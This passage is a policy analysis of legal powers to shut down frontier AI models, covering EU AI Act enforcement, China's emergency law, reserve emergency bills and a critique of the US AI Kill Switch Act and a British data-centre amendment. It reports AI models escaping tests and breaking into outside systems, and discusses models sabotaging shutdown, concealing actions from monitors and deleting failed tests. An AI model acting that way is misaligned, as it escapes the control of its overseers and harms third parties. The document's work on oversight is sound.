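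1. It can demand documents and information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.
2. It can evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and to ask for access through an API or to the source code.
3. It can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
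4. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

Under Article 93 the Commission makes requests, but it can fine a company that ignores one. In the spring, before it had this power, the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model and could only ask. A spokesman quoted by IAPP promised that the Commission would get access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

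The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about risk across the EU. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing the model altogether. If the Commission had to act quickly, it might find withdrawal easier to use, even though it is the harsher measure. It would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate.

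### How fast Brussels can move

The Act gives companies procedural rights taken from the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under that regulation, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. In principle, the Commission could therefore withdraw a model within days.

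Fines take longer. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, governs evaluations and the proceedings that can lead to a fine. The draft provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the final text. Its summary includes written observations and access to the file but not interim measures, so it is unclear whether the final text kept them.

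The Commission has moved slowly so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about their models' escapes before the news became public in July (Foo, 2026). In late August it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

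That is more than four months from disclosure to a possible investigation, whereas the US government shut down two models in a day. The comparison is unfair in one respect because the escapes were over by the time Brussels began asking about them. But staffing would be a problem in a real emergency too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies.

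### A model that escapes before release

The inquiries have exposed a disagreement about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. According to Stanciuc's account, the Commission could therefore treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Act's exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but this is of limited help to the Commission because the companies meant to test their models in a closed environment and reached the real world by mistake.

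The Commission has the better argument when the company later sells the model in Europe, since a risk assessment would be worth little if it left out everything that happened before the sale. Its argument is weaker when the model is never released, because the guidance defines a provider as somebody who develops a model and places it on the market, and the company could say it never placed this one on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models.

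Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawing a model from the market does not help if the model is not on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a company could say it had shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested cutting models off from the internet until the developer had fixed the safety problems. That would be a much better response to an escaped model, but because it is a measure to reduce risk, it would presumably have to wait for an evaluation.

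The Commission also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. Soares says OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required on an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission can now interview company staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so it might learn of the next incident sooner.

### China's four phases

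China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest what each could involve for AI:

- Prevention and preparedness: developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and set up contacts with the authorities.
- Monitoring and early warning: developers test their models regularly, and cloud companies look for signs that a model is copying itself.
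- Response and rescue: developers suspend access to the model, and cloud companies cut off its hardware.
- Recovery and reconstruction: investigators find out what went wrong without looking for someone to punish, and officials revise the plans.

In the response phase, the law lets the authorities requisition property, close premises and stop business activities that might make the harm worse. Local governments handle most incidents, and the State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge of the most serious. Emergency measures have no fixed end date and last until the danger is under control. Governments must report their decisions to the standing committee of the people's congress at their own level. This is a weak check in a one-party state, and a company is unlikely to get a court to overturn an order from the central government.

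China's emergency response law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public security. It has no separate category for AI, so officials would have to fit an escaped model into one of these. A new National Emergency Response Plan made this easier in February 2025 by adding AI security to a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the leadership is seriously considering AI catastrophes. That seems fair, but the listing doesn't give officials a procedure for stopping a model.

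In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued more detailed guidance. The guidance sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. It applies the same four phases to AI service providers.

### What China has not built

The largest gap is in testing. Companies must register public-facing generative models that could influence public opinion, and the models must first pass a security assessment. The April 2025 standard for these assessments covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness, personal rights and reliability. An earlier draft, from February 2024, included a request for developers to watch for models that could copy themselves or help make biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on that draft and require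 tests for catastrophic risks before registering a model.

They also want every frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy, a document that lists dangerous abilities and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. Few Chinese companies have done this voluntarily. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, but none had done so when the paper appeared. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluations.

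Such policies would fill only part of the gap. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, they mainly serve the first two phases, and they work only if the company honours its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. China also has no general AI law that would make the policies compulsory. Like the EU's rules, a registration system for public services might miss a model that escapes before release.

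The closest thing to a test came in early 2026, when Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This shows Beijing can get state bodies to act fast, but the regulators were mainly worried about data security and did not have to find or stop a running system.

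### The three systems compared

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious damage that is happening or about to happen | A breach of the AI Act or a serious risk; no emergency needed | An incident of a kind the emergency law covers |
| Who decides | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | The European Commission | Local governments or the State Council |
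| What they can order | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could | Information, access, safety measures, withdrawal | Requisition, closure, a halt to business activity |
| Whom they can reach | Anyone in Britain | Developers that sell in the EU | Anyone in China |
| How long it lasts | 30 days, renewable | No fixed limit | Until the danger is under control |
| Who reviews it | Parliament within days, and the courts | The EU's courts | People's congresses, on paper |

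Of the three, Britain has the best controls on its emergency power. Ministers can act directly on the computers running AI, but they must get Parliament's approval within days. The EU's powers over AI models apply to the developer rather than to the computers. If copies of a model were in a Frankfurt data centre, the Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from sale, but German authorities would have to deal with the data centre under their own laws.

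The Commission is the best placed to learn about a model before a crisis, because it can demand documents and inspect the model without waiting for one. British ministers can't do this under the 2004 Act, and officials who don't know what a model can do will struggle to show that serious damage is about to occur.

China has gone furthest in including AI in its general emergency system, so officials at each level already have a chain of command to follow. It could probably shut down a data centre faster than Britain could. But a company there would have little chance of challenging a mistaken order, and local officials who fear blame may be slow to report an incident to Beijing, as they were in the first weeks of Covid-19.

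## Drafting emergency bills and holding them in reserve

A legislature that finds a gap in its emergency law can pass a new power straight away and leave it dormant, as Britain did in 2004. Or it can draft a bill in advance and vote on it only when a crisis comes. Presidents can also draft orders in secret under powers they believe they already have.

| | Reserve bill | Dormant statute | Secret draft order |
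|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Britain's draft pandemic flu bill | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Presidential Emergency Action Documents |
| Speed in a crisis | Days or weeks | Hours or days | As long as it takes to sign |
| Legitimacy | Legislators vote knowing what has happened | Legislators voted in calm, without knowing | No vote on the order itself |
| Secrecy | Public or private | Public | Classified |
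| Risk of misuse | None before enactment, more if it passes in haste | Lasts as long as the law | Lasts as long as the draft, and outsiders can't see it |

### Orders waiting for a signature

Officials wrote the first Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs) under President Eisenhower, in case of a nuclear attack. Each is an order, proclamation or message to Congress that the president can sign as soon as the emergency occurs. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, counted 56 in effect in 2017. Past versions provided for martial law, news censorship and the detention of "dangerous persons". The government has never declassified one, and the centre found no evidence that any congressional committee had seen them. In CBS News' *Rewriting the limits of presidential powers*, the former senator Gary Hart said he had never heard of them, despite holding security clearances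 for most of 50 years.

Some of them concern communications. According to the Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022), officials in the George W. Bush administration reviewed at least one order for using Section 706 of the Communications Act and seem to have added three more. As the Ohio example showed, cutting off a network would leave an escaped model running inside the data centre. Nobody outside the government can tell whether a newer document deals with AI, or whether its drafters have noticed this problem. Secrecy is a practical weakness as well as a danger to civil liberties, because the engineers who run data centres can't point out mistakes in an order they have never seen.

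A president could also sign a draft that has no legal basis. One draft emergency order, not known to be a PEAD, would have expanded federal control over elections. Critics said no statute allowed this, and President Trump denied considering it, according to PBS News' *Trump says he's not mulling a draft executive order*.

### The bank rescue of 2008

In February 2008 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked his staff to work out options for a worsening financial crisis, according to a history from Brookings (2018), a Washington think tank. *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009), by a Treasury official who helped write the plan, dates the first written list to March. The options were to buy banks' bad assets, insure them, put capital into the banks, or guarantee far more refinanced mortgages. In April Paulson took the plan, now titled "Break the Glass", to the Federal Reserve chairman,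 Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

The Treasury didn't ask Congress for any of this in the spring. Swagel recalls that officials saw little chance of approval until Paulson and Bernanke could say that the crisis was "at the doorstep", when it might be too late to prevent it. Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders on 18 September, the week Lehman Brothers failed, and asked for $700 billion. The House voted down a first bill, and Congress passed a revised one on 3 October.

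The list probably saved the Treasury some days of internal argument. But it was only a list of options, so officials still had to write a bill during a panic. Their first draft would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress allowed court review and added the Congressional Oversight Panel. Six months later, the panel was publishing reports such as *Assessing Treasury's Strategy* (2009).

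Paulson's choice from the list also turned out to be the wrong one. He meant to buy bad assets, but as markets got worse the Treasury switched to injecting capital into nearly 700 lenders, according to another paper from Brookings (2018). It could switch because the act also let it buy securities directly from banks, as Brookings (2008) noted.

Broad wording therefore saved the law from being useless. But it also let the Treasury inject capital, which Swagel is sure Congress would never have approved if asked. An AI bill has the same difficulty. If it only lets officials disconnect rented machines, it may not fit the actual crisis, but a bill that allows "any necessary measure" takes the main decision away from the legislature.

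### From a flu bill to the Coronavirus Act

Britain's draft *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* of 21 January 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2020) has 22 clauses and seven schedules. Most would help public services cope when many people were ill or dying, for example by quickly registering extra nurses and simplifying the paperwork for deaths.

According to *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Office briefing dated 9 March (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), this draft became the basis of the Covid-19 bill. Departments had to check whether they now needed measures they had rejected for flu, and what else a bad outbreak of the new virus would require. They also had to confirm that each clause was necessary to prevent significant harm and that only an Act of Parliament could achieve its aim.

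Officials were only partly right to think the legal needs were "not fundamentally distinct" from those of a flu pandemic, a view recorded in a paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. The *Coronavirus Bill Explanatory Notes* (2020) show that the bill ministers introduced on 19 March also covered gatherings, potentially infectious people, port operations and the postponement of elections, none of which is in the January draft's list of contents. That draft was mainly about coping with an epidemic, and many of the new powers were for slowing it down.

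The draft clearly saved time. The bill had its second reading, the first main debate, on 23 March (House of Commons Library, 2020) and became law on 25 March (UK government, 2020), six days after its introduction and six days ahead of the government's target. Ministers had acted even sooner under an existing statute, using a 1984 public health act to make their first coronavirus regulations on 10 February.

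Legislators had less than a week to scrutinise clauses that officials had already written in January. In Wales, the committees that normally examine requests for the Assembly's consent did not examine this one in the usual way, according to the Senedd (2020), the Welsh parliament. If the government had published the flu draft, Parliament could have examined the existing clauses earlier and spent that week on the new ones.

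The bill would expire after two years, and ministers could switch individual powers on and off during that time. One contentious measure relaxed councils' duties to provide social care. Hammond and Sweeney expected ministers to use it for only a few weeks around the peak.

### Old proposals in the USA PATRIOT Act

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Much of its content predated the attacks. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that the government turned past reports on intelligence and law enforcement into legislation. In *The USA PATRIOT Act*, a defence of the law, the Justice Department presented this continuity as an advantage, saying that investigators had used many of the same tools against organised crime for decades.

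Reusing old ideas presumably saved time, because officials already knew how the tools worked, but it is less clear that the tools suited the new problem. Limits that are adequate in a drugs case, where a trial usually follows, may be too weak for secret intelligence work.

The Senate passed the Act 98 to 1 and the House passed it 357 to 66, but *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I* describes a widespread view among legal scholars that the administration rushed it through without the usual procedure. An essay in Boston Review says many members of Congress didn't read it, partly because it was almost unreadable. The Act consists largely of insertions into and deletions from other statutes, so readers have to consult those statutes to understand it.

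### Writing a reserve bill for AI

Even the Coronavirus Act took six days to pass, longer than the 48 hours in the scenario from Wasil and colleagues. A legislature can sometimes act faster, but officials can't count on it. Any power they need in the first two days must already be law, along with the limits that make it safe to keep. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to legislate as soon as possible, so that the government no longer has to improvise with laws not designed for frontier AI. A reserve bill is better suited to measures that can wait a week or two, or that legislators won't accept until after a disaster.

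The drafting team first chooses its scenarios. The LessWrong post advises AI organisations to prepare for the one to three crises they think most likely, and a small team could manage a similar number. The team then checks how existing law would apply to each scenario, as with the escaped model in Ohio, and notes where officials would lack the powers they need. The British test of necessity helps the team leave out clauses that a regulation or a phone call could replace.

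Next, the team writes a separate module for each gap, so that legislators can pass the ones they need and leave the rest. Chatham House recommends a similar structure for pre-drafted agreements, with a fixed core, parts that can change to suit the crisis, and enforcement by bodies that already exist. Chatham House also wants governments to have domestic contingency powers, including rapid demands for data and temporary limits on operations, subject to judicial boundaries. An American set might look like this:

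| Illustrative module | Gap it would fill | Reserve or enact now? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting rented machines | A cloud company refuses to act and there is no foreign link | Enact now, with strict limits |
| Protection from lawsuits | A company fears its customer will sue if it obeys | Enact now |
| Emergency hiring | Federal hiring takes months | Enact now, since misuse would do little harm |
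| Emergency money | Agencies can't pay for extra computing power or contractors | Reserve, with the sum left blank |
| Limits on publishing weights | A new class of open model helps attackers | Reserve, because it is contentious and depends on the facts |

The clause in the British papers covering health workers against negligence claims applied to work done during the emergency, but patients might sue years afterwards. The second module's protection for a cloud company likewise has to outlast the emergency power it complied with, or a customer could wait for the sunset clause to take effect and then sue.

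Consultation can be public or private. On 4 March 2020, two weeks before ministers introduced the coronavirus bill, the British government's emergency committee agreed that confidential talks with "trusted stakeholders" should begin. A few days later, the officials in charge of the negligence clause still couldn't discuss claims with the health bodies that would handle them without revealing the clause. Private drafts may also leak. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential AI safety bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws.

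Governments should publish the emergency bills they hold in reserve, and keep telephone numbers and technical procedures in a confidential playbook. The best reason for keeping a bill secret is that attackers could learn from it what officials can't yet do, but anyone can already find those gaps by reading the existing laws.

Someone has to maintain the bill after it is drafted. In Britain, the health department and the Cabinet Office's emergency planners led the work on the flu bill, and the March papers list an official for most clauses. Britain's technology department did not survive a reorganisation, so whoever maintains an AI bill should work in an office that is likely to last.

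The LessWrong post recommends updating crisis plans twice a year, and a reserve bill on AI probably needs updating as often. Some events, such as court rulings, should prompt an earlier revision. In June 2008, Justice Department lawyers were revising a PEAD because of a recent Supreme Court decision. The tariff ruling of February 2026 was a similar reason to revise any AI draft that relied on a broad reading of "regulate".

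### What state legislatures can prepare

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In April, The Progressive complained that the California and New York laws were designed for ongoing oversight, not crisis response.

California has since begun to address this, partly by returning to an earlier proposal. The safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required a "kill switch". Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom ordered officials to recommend how to require one after AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations in 2026. The vetoed bill had in effect become a reserve bill by accident, but its cost threshold was out of date by then, so legislators could not simply pass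 it again.

The order gave officials about two months to make recommendations, and four outside experts and the state's emergency services office advised them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the recommendations, which include letting the state order an immediate shutdown. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's announcement doesn't define an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes a federal bill outline, published a day later, for the same omission.

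States have little ready-made text to draw on, but a proposed California ballot measure contains some. It would let a commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. The text, published by the California Attorney General, identifies covered companies by several tests, including AI revenue above $500 million and training runs above 10^26 operations. The commission could adjust the training threshold, so the measure would be less likely to go out of date than the vetoed bill.

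Other states could start with their constitutions. Thirty-five have a version of a Cold War provision for keeping the government running after a catastrophe. Legislatures have rarely used these provisions, and courts have not settled what triggers them, so it is unclear whether an AI attack that crippled a state's networks would count. A legislature could clarify this by proposing an amendment now. It could also decide how to meet at short notice, since some legislatures are out of session for much of the year and the Texas legislature normally meets only every second year. Governors may not be able to handle a crisis alone until the legislature meets, because many states limited governors' emergency powers after Covid-19.

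A state's order would have limited reach. California could give orders to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there, but not easily to a data centre in Ohio. Congress could also override state AI laws, as the Trump administration proposed in March. A state should therefore draft its emergency module so that it can stay in force if the rest of its AI law is overridden.

### How a reserve bill goes wrong

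An outdated draft bill can be worse than none, because officials in a hurry will use whatever text they have. If whoever maintains it has missed two revisions, it would be safer to treat the draft as notes for a new bill.

Drafts also grow too broad when departments add clauses to a bill that is certain to pass. In March 2020 Britain's environment department asked to add a power to demand information from food companies, which it had drafted for Yellowhammer, the government's plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. The request was reasonable, since food supply was a concern and the power would apply only if companies refused to cooperate. But a department could add a much less relevant clause in the same way, and legislators with only a few days to read the bill might not notice.

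A committee can hold hearings on the published draft before any crisis, so that legislators know what they are passing. Drafters should write a self-contained text and avoid long strings of amendments to other laws. When the government introduces the bill, it can attach a list of every change since the hearings. Clauses that the committee has examined could then last several months, while late additions expire after 30 days unless the legislature votes to keep them.

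## Writing the terms of a shutdown power

A standby shutdown power can be a useful safeguard or a dangerous one, depending on how it is worded. Drafters have to decide who must obey, what triggers the power, who uses it, what that person can order and for how long, how a company can appeal, and what happens if it refuses. The June order against Anthropic left most of this open. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

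The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress) is an attempt to supply one. The table compares its terms with those of Sobel's British amendment.

| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop it would cost over $100 million | Data-centre operators |
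| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise of a network poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of State |
| Measures | Any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown | Shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems in it |
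| Duration | No limit | No limit |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | To the High Court, once officials have used their enforcement powers |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | A criminal offence, and officials can close the premises |
| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |

### Who has to obey

The $100 million threshold is based on what the computing would cost at American cloud prices, so a company can't get under it by using its own cheap chips. The vetoed California bill used the same figure, which would soon have been out of date. Under H.R. 9917, the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. This fits Lieu's general view that Congress should set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, as reported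 in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). But the bill puts no limits on the updates. Congress could make them harder to abuse by letting the department move the threshold only within a fixed range, say $10 million to $1 billion.

The revenue test is ambiguous. A company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means a particular model, the law would not have covered Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026, because the model had earned nothing in 2025. A more sensible reading is that a company qualifies through revenue from any of its large models, and the law then applies to all of them. This reading would also cover a model used only internally. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those offered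 to third parties. A laboratory that sells nothing is exempt on either reading, however powerful its model.

The bill mostly doesn't cover open-weight models. It applies to companies that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and publishing weights for download probably doesn't count. When the department updates the bill's definitions, it must consider how companies release their weights, so it could try to broaden the definitions, but a broader definition wouldn't recall copies already downloaded. The bill could still cover a company that hosts an open model for customers and earns enough from it, and that company could at least end its own service.

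The bill's most serious omission is the cloud company that only rents out machines. The bill lets the Secretary give orders to "the covered entity at issue", which in the Ohio example would most naturally be the developer. The cloud company isn't operating the model or offering it to anyone, even if it sells a large model of its own. This is the clearest gap in existing American law, and to fill it Congress would have to add the two modules on disconnecting rented machines and protection from lawsuits.

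### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. As the bill's text in the U.S. Congress sets out, there are four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down.
- Conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
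- Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include getting hold of its own weights without permission and changing its safety restrictions.

Only the second kind requires actual harm. If a coding assistant deletes a failed test and leaves this out of the log that a monitoring program reads, it has arguably concealed an action. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misunderstood its goal might count as a loss of control. A Secretary who wanted a reason to act against a large developer could probably find one most weeks. The order would still have to be proportionate, so a court should strike down a shutdown over a deleted test. But the company might be offline until the court ruled.

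The low threshold is useful because a model that resists shutdown or hides from its monitors may be about to do something much worse. A drafter could keep it for mild measures, such as demanding records or slowing the service, and require a credible risk of severe harm for a full shutdown.

### The two incidents behind the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both this incident and the Anthropic affair. The bill's text probably covers neither.

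All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers try to provoke sabotage and concealment, and a company that had to report each time they succeeded might test less. But in a statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said its incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

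The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. This is a good argument, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which need not take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI could say that the whole episode was part of a structured test that went wrong. Congress could prevent this dispute by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to the test.

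The Anthropic case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws while testing it, but nobody has shown that anyone died or lost $100 million. The model didn't resist shutdown or hide from its monitors. Officials worried about what attackers might do with it later. Under the bill's text, danger alone isn't enough, although Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the bill as covering models that the government "deems too dangerous".

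The text therefore leaves a gap for imminent attacks by people. Suppose the FBI learns on a Friday that a gang has found a way around a model's safeguards and plans to use it against hospitals on Monday. The model is only following the gang's instructions and has done no damage yet, so there may be no covered incident until the attack disrupts the hospitals. Even then, officials would have to show 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, which is hard to do early in an attack, before anyone has added up the losses. Most developers would surely agree to block the gang's accounts if the Secretary asked, but the Secretary couldn't yet order them to.

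The bill does mention a "credible risk" of an incident, in its instructions on the technical controls companies should maintain. Extending that phrase to the order power would close the gap, but it would also make the power easier to abuse, because a prediction is harder to disprove than a claim about a past event. An order based on a prediction should therefore expire sooner, perhaps after 72 hours.

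### Fifteen days to report

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If officials had only 48 hours to act, as in the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the company could obey the law and still tell the Secretary almost two weeks too late.

The Secretary might hear sooner from a victim, a cloud company or a whistleblower, and could then demand documents and testimony. Fifteen days is reasonable for a full account of what went wrong, but an emergency power also needs an early warning. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which Sobel proposed his amendment, requires a first notice of a cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Luke Myer, a Labour MP, called this a practical improvement in the June debate. An American version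 could require a short notice within 24 hours and keep the 15-day deadline for the full report.

### What the Secretary can order

The Secretary, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order any action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated controls, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier model.

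These smaller measures may be the most valuable part of the bill. An order of this kind in June could have restricted only Fable 5's cybersecurity functions. But the department only has to consider requiring graduated controls. If it doesn't require them, a company ordered to disable one capability may only be able to switch off everything.

A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks by audit or inspection. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model and lets the company restore it if the order was a mistake. Alexander and Simon (2026) also favour preservation in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, which discusses whether future AI systems might have legal rights. They think a reversible suspension, which stores a system's weights and state, could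 be adequate for safety in almost every relevant scenario, and that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The main drawback of preservation is that somebody could still steal the stored weights.

The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A flat maximum deters large companies less than small ones. It is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year, but less than 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Above $7.3 billion a year, a company's daily revenue exceeds the fine, so a very large one might find it cheaper to pay than to shut down a popular model, if it considered only the money. Setting the fine as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would avoid this problem.

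The department must also give notice and offer a hearing before it can fine anyone, so the fine would come too late to stop a dangerous model. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would be faster, since a judge could order the company to comply. The bill doesn't let officials turn the system off themselves.

### Appeals and the missing end date

If the Secretary gives an order at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has up to five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that uses its full 48 hours will therefore know the outcome by noon on the following Monday. It also has 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

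This is better than what Anthropic had in June. Keeping the order in force during the petition is also right for a real emergency, because otherwise a company could delay any shutdown by filing a form. But the petition goes to the official who gave the order, who can refuse it without giving a reason, and the bill sets no deadline for the court.

A challenge under the US Constitution is likely. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of lawsuits that AI rules might face, warns that requiring government approval may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away. A shutdown order seems at least as likely to raise them, since it stops a business already running. American courts have long let officials act first in an emergency if the owner can contest the decision afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted in 1908, on these grounds, that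 Chicago could destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing. The right to go to court therefore probably makes the bill defensible, but requiring written reasons and a quick ruling would make it easier to defend.

Only the developer can petition the Secretary, even though a shutdown may harm a customer such as a hospital more than it harms the developer. The developer must notify its customers of the order. The bill tells the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules on technical controls, but gives no such instruction for emergency orders. A drafter could let essential services apply for a temporary exemption on the first day.

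The lack of an end date is the easiest flaw to correct. As the bill stands, an order stays in force until the Secretary lifts it or a court overturns it, even if the company fixed the problem months ago. The report to Congress has no deadline. An order could instead lapse after 14 days unless the Secretary makes a new written finding, and after 30 days unless a judge agrees to extend it. It should also state what the company must fix. These limits would cause little delay, because they apply only after the first response, and they would reduce the harm from a mistaken or malicious order.

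### The British amendment on data centres

Under Sobel's amendment, orders go to the operator of the building where a model runs. This would cover an escaped copy running on rented machines, which the American bill probably doesn't. The power also applies earlier, because its trigger, a "catastrophic risk", requires only a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, a significant loss of national security capability or severe harm to human life.

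But the definitions undermine this. The amendment, as reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), requires that an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre helped to cause the compromise. A system counts only if somebody has made it available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services. In the Slough example, an escaped model was attacking hospitals, but nobody had made it available to them or to the public. Read literally, the amendment would not let the minister switch it off. Its supporters surely didn't intend this, and deleting the definition would solve the problem.

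The text mentions an immediate right to High Court review only where officials have used their enforcement powers, for instance by turning the systems off themselves. An operator who obeyed a direction at once would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The right is therefore narrower than one supporter, the Labour MP Melanie Ward, suggested when she told the Commons that any operator who received a direction would have it.

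The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June but did not vote on it. MPs voted on three other changes to the bill and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill passed that day without the shutdown power and went to the House of Lords.

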